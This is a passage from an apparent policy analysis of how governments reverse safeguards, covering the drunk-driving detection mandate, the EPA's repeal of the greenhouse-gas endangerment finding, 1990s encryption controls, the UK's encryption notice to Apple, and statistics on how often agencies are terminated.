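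Errors would affect some drivers more than others. A camera that misreads one person's eyes might stop that person from driving every morning and never affect other drivers. The owner of a 1974 car could satisfy the interlock by buckling in the groceries, but a sober driver whom the system classifies as drunk has no obvious way to prove otherwise. An override would help, but drunk drivers could use it too.

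Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, made this point when he tried to block funding for the mandate. In the House debate, as reported by ArcaMax, he asked how a driver could "appeal your sentence" and imagined a car that disabled itself because its owner had swerved in a snowstorm. His example applies to systems that monitor steering, but the law also allows breath or skin sensors, which would not react to snow. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had helped lead the original bill, replied that drunk drivers would kill more people if Massie's amendment passed.

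Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", and Andy Harris, chair of the conservative House Freedom Caucus, compared it to "Big Brother riding shotgun", according to Rep. Michael Cloud's *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. The law defines a system that works inside the car and does not mention government remote control. Rumours about the system spread widely enough that Consumer Reports published *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* in July 2026 to correct them. Privacy is still a fair concern, since a camera that watches a driver's eyes produces data that someone could keep or demand. NHTSA lists privacy among the issues it must settle.

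The main attempts to stop the mandate have gone as follows:

- In November 2023 the House rejected an amendment to defund it by 229 votes to 201. Rep. Harriet Hageman's *Hageman Fights Law That Mandates Government-Controlled 'Kill Switch' In All Cars* (2023) records that 19 Republicans voted to keep the funding and two Democrats voted to end it.
- On January 22, 2026 Massie's amendment failed by a wider margin, 268 to 164, as House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 7148* (2026) shows.
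- That spring, two Republicans offered amendments to repeal the section outright: Roy (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, and Burlison (2026), in *Amendment Offered by Mr. Burlison of Missouri*.
- In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 to add a ban on funding to the transport budget for the next year. It then approved the whole bill by 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving 'Kill Switch'* (2026). Instead of writing a rule, the department "may study" the technology.
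- In July Representative Scott Perry introduced the No Kill Switches in Cars Act, a repeal bill that McGreevy (2026), in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'*, describes.

A committee vote does not change the law, and the two votes of the full House suggest that the threat of inconvenience is not enough to defeat a safeguard. Support for defunding fell from 201 votes to 164 even as the "kill switch" became better known. CBT News' *House rejects GOP bid to block anti-drunken driving technology in new vehicles* attributes the January margin partly to a 15-year campaign by MADD. But this technology has not yet locked anyone out of a car, whereas in 1974 members of Congress were responding to a year of experience with seat-belt interlocks.

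Delay has so far held back the safeguard more than its opponents in Congress have. The final rule was due in November 2024, but the law allows up to three more years if the Secretary finds that a workable standard is not yet possible. *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a critical column in the conservative outlet Blaze Media, reported in October 2026 that there was still no regulation.

The agency has reasons for the delay besides accuracy. A safety standard must include an objective test, so NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. The agency must also decide what a car should do if it detects during a trip that the driver is impaired, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause the kind of crash the law is meant to prevent. But NHTSA has not decided how accurate the technology must be, so manufacturers have no target, and opponents can dismiss any error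 rate as too high.

Safety ratings may bring the technology into cars without a rule. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to add features that address risky behaviour, such as impaired driving, to the criteria for its top award by 2030, and NHTSA is considering using its own ratings programme to list cars that have the technology. Under ratings alone, manufacturers would be free to leave it out, as they were with start-stop.

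## Vehicle greenhouse-gas standards: cost estimates and the finding beneath the rules

Unlike start-stop, the greenhouse-gas limits that the EPA repealed on February 12, 2026 were invisible to most drivers, because they applied to average emissions across all the cars a company sold in a model year. Opponents therefore focused on the limits' cost and on whether the EPA had the power to set them.

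### The finding and the limits built on it

In 1999, 19 organisations asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles. The EPA refused in 2003, arguing that the Clean Air Act gave it no power over climate change, and Massachusetts and 11 other states sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that greenhouse gases are "air pollutants" under the act (Congressional Research Service, *Clean Air Act*, 2026).

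Section 202(a) of the Clean Air Act requires the EPA's Administrator to set standards for any pollutant from new vehicles that, in the Administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare" (quoted in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation*, 2026). The Administrator made that judgement in December 2009, in a decision known as the endangerment finding, which did not itself limit any emissions. The decision concluded that six greenhouse gases endanger people through heat, worse air quality, extreme weather and rising seas. It also concluded that American vehicles contribute to the problem, since in 2005 they produced about 4% of the world's greenhouse gases and 23% of the country's.

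The EPA then set limits for each model year. For cars and light trucks, the sequence ran as follows:

| Year of decision | What the EPA did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Set the first limits, for model years 2012 to 2016 | New |
| 2012 | Lowered the limit by roughly 5% a year, to a projected average of 163 grams of carbon dioxide per mile in 2025 | Tighter |
| 2020 | Cut the yearly reduction to 1.5% for model years 2021 to 2026 | Looser |
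| 2021 | Restored steeper cuts, to a projected 161 grams in 2026 | Tighter |
| 2024 | Extended the cuts to a projected 85 grams in 2032 | Tighter |
| 2026 | Repealed the finding and every limit, including those for heavy trucks | Removed |

In 2020 the EPA had loosened the limits but kept the finding, so the next administration needed only a new rule to tighten them again. Without the finding, the EPA has neither the duty nor the power to limit greenhouse gases from vehicles, so all of those limits end at once. Aircraft have a separate finding from 2016, and power plants are regulated under another part of the act, so their limits did not end automatically.

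### The EPA's case for repeal and the replies

In the final rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the EPA mainly argues that it never had the authority to set greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. It reads "air pollution" in section 202(a) as pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, such as smog, not through changes in the global climate. It also argues that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress must clearly authorize an agency to make decisions of such economic importance.

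Opponents reply that the Supreme Court settled the point in 2007. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Trump EPA Rule Places No Value on Americans' Health and Well-Being* notes that courts have since repeatedly rejected challenges to the finding. The act also counts effects on "weather" and "climate" as effects on welfare, which is hard to reconcile with a purely local reading. Still, the EPA's chances are better than they would have been in 2009. None of the five justices in the 2007 majority is still on the Court, and in 2022 the Court relied on the major questions doctrine to restrict the EPA's authority over carbon emissions from power plants.

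The EPA's second argument is that regulating vehicle emissions is futile. It calculates that even ending all greenhouse-gas emissions from U.S. vehicles would change temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them. But the question under the statute is whether vehicles "contribute" to dangerous pollution, and almost any single source of a global problem looks negligible by the EPA's test. The agency has a partial answer, because it acknowledged in the 2009 finding that a source of local pollution would usually need a larger share of emissions to count as contributing.

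Cost plays a smaller part in the legal case than in the publicity. In the final rule, the EPA mentions "immense burdens" as a reason why futile limits would be unreasonable, but it dropped a separate argument that expensive new cars keep older, dirtier ones on the road.

It also dropped its challenge to the science. The August 2025 proposal had relied on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had chosen. A federal court ruled in January 2026 that the group had violated the law on open meetings and balanced membership, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

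Arguing that the EPA lacks legal authority has two advantages for opponents of the limits. If the courts agree, only Congress can restore the limits, and a later administration cannot do so by citing new evidence. The EPA also avoids having to explain why a milder change would not have been enough, the issue on which NHTSA lost *State Farm*, because an agency without authority cannot set even mild limits.

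Health and environmental groups sued in the federal appeals court in Washington on February 18, and 24 states followed in March. On April 22 the court put off scheduling the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions (Menton 2026, *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*). In June, environmental and health groups filed another suit over the repeal's procedure (Chemnick 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

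In July most of the challengers asked for a 30-day pause, objecting that the EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public could no longer comment on it. Francis Menton, a lawyer and blogger who supports the repeal, calls this stalling in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). The challengers do have a reason to wait, since a new administration in 2029 could abandon the EPA's reading if no court has endorsed it by then. In mid-August there was still no schedule for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026) on Watts Up With That?, which also opposes the finding. The court does not appear to have ruled on the repeal by early December.

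### How one assumption reverses the result

The EPA promoted the repeal as saving more than $1.3 trillion between 2027 and 2055. An EPA fact sheet (2026) attributes about $1.1 trillion of this to cheaper vehicles and $200 billion to electric-car chargers that people would not have to buy. These figures leave out the extra money that people would spend on fuel, repairs and other running costs. The agency's regulatory impact analysis (2026) includes those costs, and under its first set of assumptions they exceed the savings by $180 billion.

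The average vehicle shows how this works. The EPA expects manufacturers to sell 469 million vehicles over the period, and dividing its totals by that number gives these amounts in present value:

- The repeal saves about $2,330 on the vehicle and $430 on charging equipment, or $2,760 altogether.
- It adds about $3,050 in fuel and other running costs, and $85 in smaller losses such as time spent refuelling.
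- The result is a net cost of about $380.

If the analyst counts only the first two and a half years of fuel costs, the $3,050 falls to about $980. The net cost of $380 then becomes a net benefit of about $1,690, even though the vehicle burns the same amount of fuel.

Two other assumptions can also reverse the result. The table changes one at a time, with totals in billions of dollars:

| Assumption changed | Savings | Costs | Net effect of repeal |
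|---|---|---|---|
| None (3% discount rate, official fuel forecast, lifetime fuel costs) | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 |
| Discount rate of 7% | 850 | 760 | +89 |
| Low oil price | 1,340 | 1,090 | +250 |
| Only 2.5 years of fuel costs | 1,290 | 500 | +790 |

The discount rate converts future money into today's value. At 3%, $1,000 of fuel bought 15 years from now counts as $642, and at 7% as $362. Repeal makes the vehicle cheaper immediately but raises fuel bills for years, so a higher rate favours repeal. Both rates have long been standard in American government analysis.

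Cheap oil strengthens the case for repeal because it makes efficient engines less valuable. The EPA justified its low-price case, in which oil costs $47 a barrel instead of $91, partly by citing President Trump's policies to lower fuel prices.

How to count fuel savings is more contentious. Many buyers won't pay $1,000 extra for a car that will save them $2,000 on fuel. If they haven't worked out the savings, a rule that gives them the efficient car makes them better off, and the analyst should count all the fuel savings. But the efficient car may lack something else they value, such as acceleration or quick refueling, and that hidden loss would offset much of the saving. The EPA says that both explanations are probably partly true and presents its results as outer limits. This is reasonable given the uncertainty, but it doesn't justify advertising the $1.3 trillion figure without the costs.

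Brigit Hirsch, an EPA spokesperson, warned against "cherry-picking" one scenario, the Daily Herald reported. Former EPA officials said the scenario with the $180 billion loss was closest to the agency's past practice.

All these figures leave out the harm from climate change, which the limits were meant to reduce. The EPA estimates that repeal will add 8.3 billion tons of greenhouse gases by 2055, more than four years' worth of emissions from all American transport, but does not put a dollar value on them. Earlier analyses used a "social cost of carbon", an estimate of the damage from one more ton. The first Trump administration put it at between $1 and $7, partly because it counted only damage inside the United States. The Biden administration's EPA used about $190. Leaving aside discounting and changes in the value over time, 8.3 billion tons would do $58 billion of damage at $7 a ton and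 about $1.6 trillion at $190. At about $95 a ton, the damage would cancel out even the $790 billion gain in the table.

In 2024 the EPA estimated that its new limits would bring net benefits of about $2 trillion for cars and lighter trucks and $280 billion for heavy trucks, including climate and health gains. In 2026 it found that removing the limits would bring net benefits in three of four scenarios. The Congressional Research Service cautions that the two estimates are hard to compare, because the 2026 analysis assigned no value to climate effects or to the health effects of other pollutants.

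*Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), an outside analysis by the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, estimates that repeal costs society $710 billion through 2050, counting only cars and light trucks. Buyers gain $717 billion from cheaper vehicles and other effects, but higher fuel costs leave them $170 billion worse off overall. Manufacturers gain $864 billion in profit because they no longer have to sell efficient and electric cars in greater numbers than customers want. Climate damage of $1.4 trillion outweighs that gain.

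Without the climate damage, the same model would show a gain of roughly $690 billion. Whether the repeal is good for the country therefore depends mostly on the value placed on carbon emissions. Reasonable people can disagree about that value, though zero is hard to defend. The claim that households will save money is weaker, because in this model they lose even if climate damage is set to zero. The institute also modelled the hidden losses to buyers directly and put them at $114 billion, compared with the $665 billion that the 2.5-year limit implies. Its estimate excludes the health effects of dirtier air.

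### The analysis behind the first rollback

The government had reversed its own cost-benefit estimate once before. In 2016, federal analysts estimated that the fuel-economy standards planned for model years 2022 to 2025 would bring net benefits of about $88 billion. In August 2018, the first Trump administration proposed freezing the standards at their 2020 level and estimated that keeping the planned standards would cost the country a net $176 billion.

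*Flawed Analyses of U.S. Auto Fuel Economy Standards* (Bento, Gillingham and colleagues, 2018), a *Science* article by eleven economists and engineers, compared the government's 2016 and 2018 analyses and concluded that the later one had discarded at least $112 billion in benefits. Weaker standards make new cars cheaper, which also lowers the price of used ones, so people should own more cars. The 2018 model instead predicted that the freeze would shrink the national fleet by 6 million vehicles by 2029. The government assumed that fewer cars would mean fewer crashes, and counted the lives saved as a benefit of weaker standards. It also left out climate damage outside the United States and estimated the cost of meeting the standards at more than twice the 2016 figure.

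Some of the critics worked at Resources for the Future, so their article and the institute's 2026 estimate are not fully independent. But the error about the fleet does not depend on anyone's view of climate policy. The final 2020 rule required small yearly improvements instead of a freeze. By then the government's estimate of the net effect was close to zero, slightly negative at a 3% discount rate and slightly positive at 7%.

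### California's waivers

Manufacturers could still have faced strict limits in California. The Clean Air Act bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but the EPA must waive the ban for California unless it finds specific faults in the state's plan. Other states can then adopt California's rules. In December 2024 the EPA granted a waiver for a rule requiring every new car sold in the state to be electric, hydrogen-powered or a plug-in hybrid by 2035.

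On June 12, 2025, President Trump signed resolutions under the Congressional Review Act that cancelled this waiver and two others for trucks. That law applies only to rules, and the Government Accountability Office had advised in March that each waiver was instead an order deciding a single state's application. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed, but the Republican majority voted to go ahead. Yet Congress relied on the Government Accountability Office's opinions to cancel the public-land plans.

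Supporters of the resolutions argued that a waiver works like a national rule, because so many states copy California that manufacturers must redesign their cars. They have a point about the effects, but California's side has the better argument on the text, since the act excludes rules of "particular applicability" and a waiver is a response to one state's request. California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions, but the act's ban on judicial review could prevent a court from deciding who is right.

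In 2025, Congress also ended tax credits for electric cars and fines for missing fuel-economy standards. Resources for the Future's *Repealing Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards Would Hurt Households Rather Than Help Them* points out that this left the EPA's limits as the only policy incentive to cut vehicle emissions.

### Why manufacturers have not always wanted full repeal

A manufacturer spends several years developing a car and then sells it for several more. The limit for model year 2025 changed in 2020 and again in 2021, and in 2026 the EPA cancelled any remaining obligations for cars already on the road. A company could have invested in efficient engines too early by relying on the 2012 schedule, or too late by relying on the 2020 one. EESI, an environmental policy institute, says the repeal will not make vehicles cheaper in the near term because planning cycles are long.

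In 2019 Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW agreed with California to keep cutting emissions by about 3.7% a year, faster than the federal government was about to require. They wanted one predictable national standard and feared years of litigation over two conflicting ones. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead backed the administration against California in court.

The finding also gave industry some legal protection. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that states could not use federal common law to sue power companies over their carbon emissions, because Congress had given the EPA the job of regulating those emissions. If the EPA does not have that job, the companies' defence against such suits is weaker. GDN Online reported that many industry groups backed ending the strict vehicle standards but were reluctant to support removing the finding itself.

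Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for damages over climate change, and the companies' appeal, which the Supreme Court was due to hear on October 5, 2026, tests how much protection they still have. The Justice Department supports the companies and argues that the Clean Air Act makes the EPA the main regulator of greenhouse gases. Chemnick (2026), in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*, suggests that the federal government may have delayed its repeal of power-plant limits to avoid contradicting itself in that case. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, said that the federal government could still argue that the Constitution reserves such matters to it, but that repealing the finding had weakened its position.

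Once the repeal was in force, car makers defended it. *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards* (Guillén, 2026) reports that in June 2026 they asked the appeals court not to bring back the Biden-era limits, warning that doing so would force them to take "drastic actions", including restricting sales of petrol cars. A sudden return of the limits would upset their plans just as earlier changes had, so their position is less inconsistent than it looks. The $864 billion in extra profit that Resources for the Future predicts for them depends on the repeal surviving until 2050, through six more presidential elections.

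## Encryption: when parts of the state want opposite things

Limits on car emissions changed with the party in the White House, but encryption policy can reverse under a single president because different parts of the government want opposite things. President Clinton's administration adopted a standard that would let the authorities read encrypted messages, promoted the idea for about four years and then gave it up. It also defended strict limits on exporting encryption before removing most of them.

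Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Banks, hospitals and businesses use it to keep out thieves and foreign spies, but it can also keep out a police officer with a warrant. In the 1990s the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, wanted to preserve their access to communications, while the Commerce Department had to weigh the interests of exporters. Even the NSA had conflicting duties, since it also advised the government on protecting government communications.

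### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had developed to encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key and release it to investigators who had legal authority for a wiretap, an arrangement called key escrow. To reduce the risk of abuse, two agencies would each hold part of the key. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the Attorney General chose the Treasury and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department.

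Clipper was both a technical safeguard and a means of access. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the existing federal standard. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so Clipper had about 17 million times as many.

NIST proposed the chip as a federal standard in July 1993 and received 298 comments from companies and individuals, nearly all opposed, according to its *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected and forwarded 225 of the comments, and most of those repeated its arguments. Many commenters feared for their privacy or suspected that the government would later ban other encryption. They also distrusted the chip's encryption method because the government kept it secret. NIST replied that publishing the method would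 let manufacturers build compatible devices without the escrow feature. It added that use of the chip was voluntary and that the administration would not seek a law against other encryption.

That reassurance weakened the case for the chip. Some commenters pointed out that criminals were unlikely to choose a telephone whose key the government held. NIST answered only that the administration wanted to make such devices widespread and affordable. A voluntary chip could help the police only if it became so common that suspects used it without thinking about the key.

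The Secretary of Commerce approved the standard in February 1994. Later that year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, described a flaw in its design in a paper that Crypto Museum lists as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. Few customers wanted the chip anyway.

In July 1996 the administration tried a new version of the policy, called "key recovery", in which trusted private companies would hold the keys. It offered easier export rules to firms that agreed to develop key-recovery products, and more than 50 companies eventually joined an alliance to do so. But the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, declined to endorse key escrow in May 1997, and the European Commission rejected it that October. American companies could then expect trouble selling these products even to allies. The policy lapsed around the end of that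 year, but *The US government bids adieu to Clipper Chip* reports that NIST did not formally retire the Clipper standard until 2015, when it listed the standard as obsolete.

Jarvis and Martin argue in *A Milestone in Encryption Control* that industry's fear of losing foreign customers did more to end the policy than Blaze's paper, which some scholars credit with ending it. They interviewed 11 people who had taken part in the debate, including officials from the NSA, the White House and the Commerce Department, but did so more than 20 years later, and only about a fifth of the people they approached agreed to take part. None of the 11 named the flaw as decisive, and the administration pursued key escrow for three years after Blaze published it. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption and was well placed to know, called industry "the strongest voice and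 the biggest factor". Richard George, a former NSA technical director, gave more weight to court rulings and public anger about privacy.

### The limits on exporting encryption

The United States had long treated encryption as a weapon for export purposes. A company needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996) reports that officials said they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption but did not expect to stop it. The licence applications also showed them what companies were developing.

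The export limits restricted a protection instead of requiring one, so they were not a technical safeguard. They also weakened security in the United States. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and did not want to build two versions of each product. Americans therefore often got the weaker version allowed for export.

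The government relaxed the rules in stages:

| Date | What companies could export without an individual licence for each sale |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits, using approved methods |
| Late 1996 | 56-bit products for two years, if the company promised to develop key recovery |
| 1998 | 56-bit products without that promise, and stronger ones for users such as insurers and health companies |
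| January 2000 | Keys of any length for most private buyers, after a technical review |
| October 2000 | The same for governments in 23 countries, including European Union members |

In 1992 a personal computer could break a 40-bit key in about a month. At the same speed, it would have needed more than 5,000 years to break a 56-bit key, though specialised machines were much faster.

Part of the struggle was over which department decided on export licences. The State Department could refuse a licence even if foreign companies sold an equivalent product, and nobody could appeal to a court. The Commerce Department normally had to consider foreign competition and decide within 120 days. In 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption to Commerce, but the security agencies kept much of their influence. His order exempted encryption from the rule about foreign competition and gave the Justice Department,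 the FBI's parent, a vote on export policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

Foreign competition was the exporters' best argument. In 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. In 1998 a presidential advisory committee found that business customers refused to buy many kinds of software without strong encryption, and that American firms were arranging for foreign partners to add it. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that "nobody looked too closely" at industry's claim that escrowed products would not sell abroad. He may be right about escrow, but the government's own advisers found that the export limits hurt business. Competition also explains the last relaxation well, because the United States changed its rules for Europe in 2000 only weeks after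 European governments freed encryption trade among themselves and with close partners.

The National Research Council's 1996 report carried unusual authority because Congress had asked for it, 13 of the 16 panel members had security clearances, and many had worked in government. The panel concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks, and recommended relaxing the export limits but not abolishing them. It also opposed aggressively promoting key escrow right away, as Tech Monitor reported. The report gave opponents of the limits a respectable authority to cite, but it did not change the policy by itself, and that autumn the administration tied exports to key recovery.

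Court cases probably influenced encryption policy more in 1999 than earlier. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, had sued for the right to publish an encryption program online. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code, the human-written text of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. A judge in Washington dismissed a similar case that year. McConnell recalled that briefings for senior officials never treated the cases as important to key escrow. But in May 1999, more than a year after the key escrow policy lapsed, a federal appeals court sided with Bernstein. Four months later, the administration announced its largest relaxation of the encryption rules. The new rules let the government ask for the case to be dismissed as moot, so it avoided the risk of a Supreme Court defeat.

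Industry pressure won votes in Congress for these arguments. Microsoft worked largely through trade associations and supported civil liberties groups. In Baker's summary, "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins". In 1999 a bill to free most encryption exports went through five committees of the House of Representatives. Congress was divided much as the executive branch was, with the Armed Services and Intelligence committees writing much stricter versions than the committees on commerce, foreign affairs and the judiciary. By changing the rules itself, the administration satisfied industry and kept the power to change them back. Vice President Gore, who announced the decision, was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

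The alliance in favour of controls had weakened too. Officials could not easily discuss spying on friendly countries, so in public they talked about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Diffie and Landau argue that the officials' proposals then came to suit the police, who need one suspect's messages under a court order. Intelligence agencies, which want to scan large volumes of traffic secretly, lost interest in proposals that did not help them do so. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security, but companies had little reason to make such products if they could not export them.

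Industry pressure backed by real foreign competition seems to best explain the relaxation, but the pressure succeeded partly because the government no longer had a common position to defend. The intelligence agencies also kept some controls. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes continuing reviews before sale, and licences for selling strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

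### Whether the government was right to give way

Most specialists now think the government was right to drop Clipper and relax the export limits. Both decisions do fairly well on the test for a justified reversal. Experience had shown that customers did not want Clipper and that the export limits were losing their effect as foreign products spread. The government had also tried to repair key escrow by moving the keys to private companies. However, it does not appear to have published an estimate of how many investigations would suffer, so the public could not judge that harm.

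The agencies had a serious case. In a classified 1992 report, the FBI warned of an "electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities, unfettered by legal process". Societies have long let police search homes and open letters with a warrant, but unbreakable encryption prevents such searches even when a judge would approve them. Baker says events have proved the NSA right, because criminals and terrorists now use strong encryption that anyone can get.

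Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who publicly supported Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that the FBI was not having much trouble with encryption at the time. Both she and Baker could be right, since few people encrypted their messages in the 1990s and many devices now encrypt them automatically. Diffie and Landau found no evidence that encryption had contributed to the intelligence failures before the attacks of September 11, 2001. A senator who called for new controls soon after the attacks got no support from the Bush administration or other members of Congress.

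The agencies also found other ways to get around encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described secret NSA efforts to weaken commercial encryption products. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the agency may have invested more in covert methods because it had lost the public argument. If so, the reversal hurt the agencies less than they had feared and gave the public less security than people thought.

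The main technical objection to guaranteed access is that unauthorized people may use it. In 1997 a group that included inventors of modern encryption warned that key escrow would make systems less secure and much more expensive. Later, the hackers who prompted the FCC's network-security ruling got into systems that telephone companies maintain for lawful wiretaps. A government can still decide the access is worth the risk, but it has to count the risk to everyone who uses the product, including people no court would let it investigate.

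Congress had not written key escrow or the export limits into law, so the administration could drop Clipper and relax the limits on its own. Statutes would have made these policies harder to reverse, which is useful only if a policy is worth keeping.

### Apple's encrypted backups in the United Kingdom

In the British dispute, the government wanted access to data that a private company, Apple, had helped its customers protect. Apple's Advanced Data Protection is an optional setting for iCloud, its online storage service. Normally Apple holds the keys to a customer's backups and can hand over the contents if the law requires it. With the setting on, only the customer's devices hold the keys to backups, photos, notes and most other files, so Apple cannot read them.

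No law required Apple to offer this. But the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the Home Secretary give a company a "technical capability notice", which requires it to maintain the ability to help investigators. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice covering iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The Washington Post revealed the notice in February, and later that month Apple stopped offering the option to new UK users and told existing ones they would eventually have to turn it off.

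Apple challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears cases about surveillance. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but in April 2025 the tribunal refused. Two campaign groups, Privacy International and Liberty, also brought a claim.

The strongest opposition came from the US government. President Trump compared the demand to something one hears about in China. In July 2025 an official in Britain's technology department told the Financial Times that the matter annoyed the American vice-president and that the Home Office would have to back down. On August 19 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand because it would have exposed Americans' data. She was defending encryption against an ally, although American intelligence officials had argued for access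 to encrypted data thirty years earlier.

The Home Office withdrew the first notice but issued another in September 2025, which reportedly covered only British users, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. American pressure had therefore protected Americans, but British users had no comparably powerful ally inside their own government and still could not turn the option on. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple filed a second in July 2026.

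On November 19, 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. The judges rejected the argument that admitting this would damage national security (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press, and the government had also let Apple discuss the matter with members of the US administration (Crane, 2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*). The contents of the notice remain secret.

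After the ruling, a government spokesperson defended the notice in a public statement, which *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes in full. The spokesperson pointed out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argued that online data should be no different. Elected governments and independent judges should decide such matters, the spokesperson said, not company boardrooms. The spokesperson added that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

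The argument about democratic control is good, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's attempt to hide the decision from voters. The word "maintain" is also misleading for customers who had turned the option on, because Apple could not read their protected files and would have had to regain an ability it had given up.

Nobody outside the case can properly apply the test for a justified reversal, because the government has not published evidence of how often the option blocked an investigation, or an estimate of how many people would be more exposed to hackers without it. The government narrowed the demand to British users, but apparently to satisfy the US government. Some secrecy is reasonable, and the tribunal agreed that publishing the notice and all the evidence would harm national security. But the government could probably publish overall figures without helping any suspect.

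In the first half of 2027, the tribunal expects to consider whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether the act lets ministers regulate the security features a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than its purpose requires. As of November 21, 2026, new users in Britain still could not turn the option on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice and the Investigatory Powers* (2026), from the anoni.net community. If Apple wins, it could offer the option in Britain again, but it would remain free to withdraw it.

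## Which safeguards last: statistics of repeal and the part played by defenders

Governments reversed the noise added to census data, the software attestations, the seat-belt interlock and the greenhouse-gas limits on cars. These cases show how a government can undo a safeguard, but finding out what makes reversal likely requires comparing them with safeguards that survived.

Suppose a government adopts 100 safeguards, 80 of them by internal order, and later reverses 20, including 16 that rested on internal orders. A person who studies only the reversals will see that 80% had this weak legal form and will probably blame it. But 64 of the 80 surviving safeguards, also 80%, rested on internal orders too, so the legal form made no difference in this example.

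Studying only survivors leads to the opposite mistake. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and reported that only 27 of 421 had ended. Lewis (2002) points out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that an agency founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 could not appear in Kaufman's data. Kaufman therefore missed many short-lived agencies, which made agencies look nearly permanent.

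One remedy is to choose cases by the strength of the repeal campaign, whether or not it succeeded. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) identifies three campaigns as the biggest in the United States since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure, based partly on counts of newspaper articles that mentioned both "Congress" and "repeal". Opponents of Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, won in 1933. Unions and their allies never won repeal of section 14b of the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, though Democratic platforms called for repealing all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980. Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, in 2017. Three cases are too few to give a success rate, but they show that a long and angry campaign can fail.

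### How often governments undo what they create

The other remedy is to list everything a government created in some period and follow each item until it ends. Researchers who do this usually report a hazard rate, the chance that something which has lasted until now will end within the next year. Small differences in the yearly risk add up. At 2% a year, 98% survive the first year, 98% of those survive the second, and so on:

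| Yearly risk | Still alive after 4 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 12% |

Lewis applied this method to 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out purely advisory bodies. By the end of 1997, 251 of them no longer existed. Lewis gives the share as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Both figures are far above Kaufman's 6%.

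Lewis used a Cox model to find out why agencies ended. The model estimates how much each circumstance multiplies the hazard rate at any age. An agency's risk of ending was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president under whom it was created. War made the risk about two and a half times as high, because presidents reorganise the government to fight. Agencies created by statute faced about half the risk of those created by executive action.

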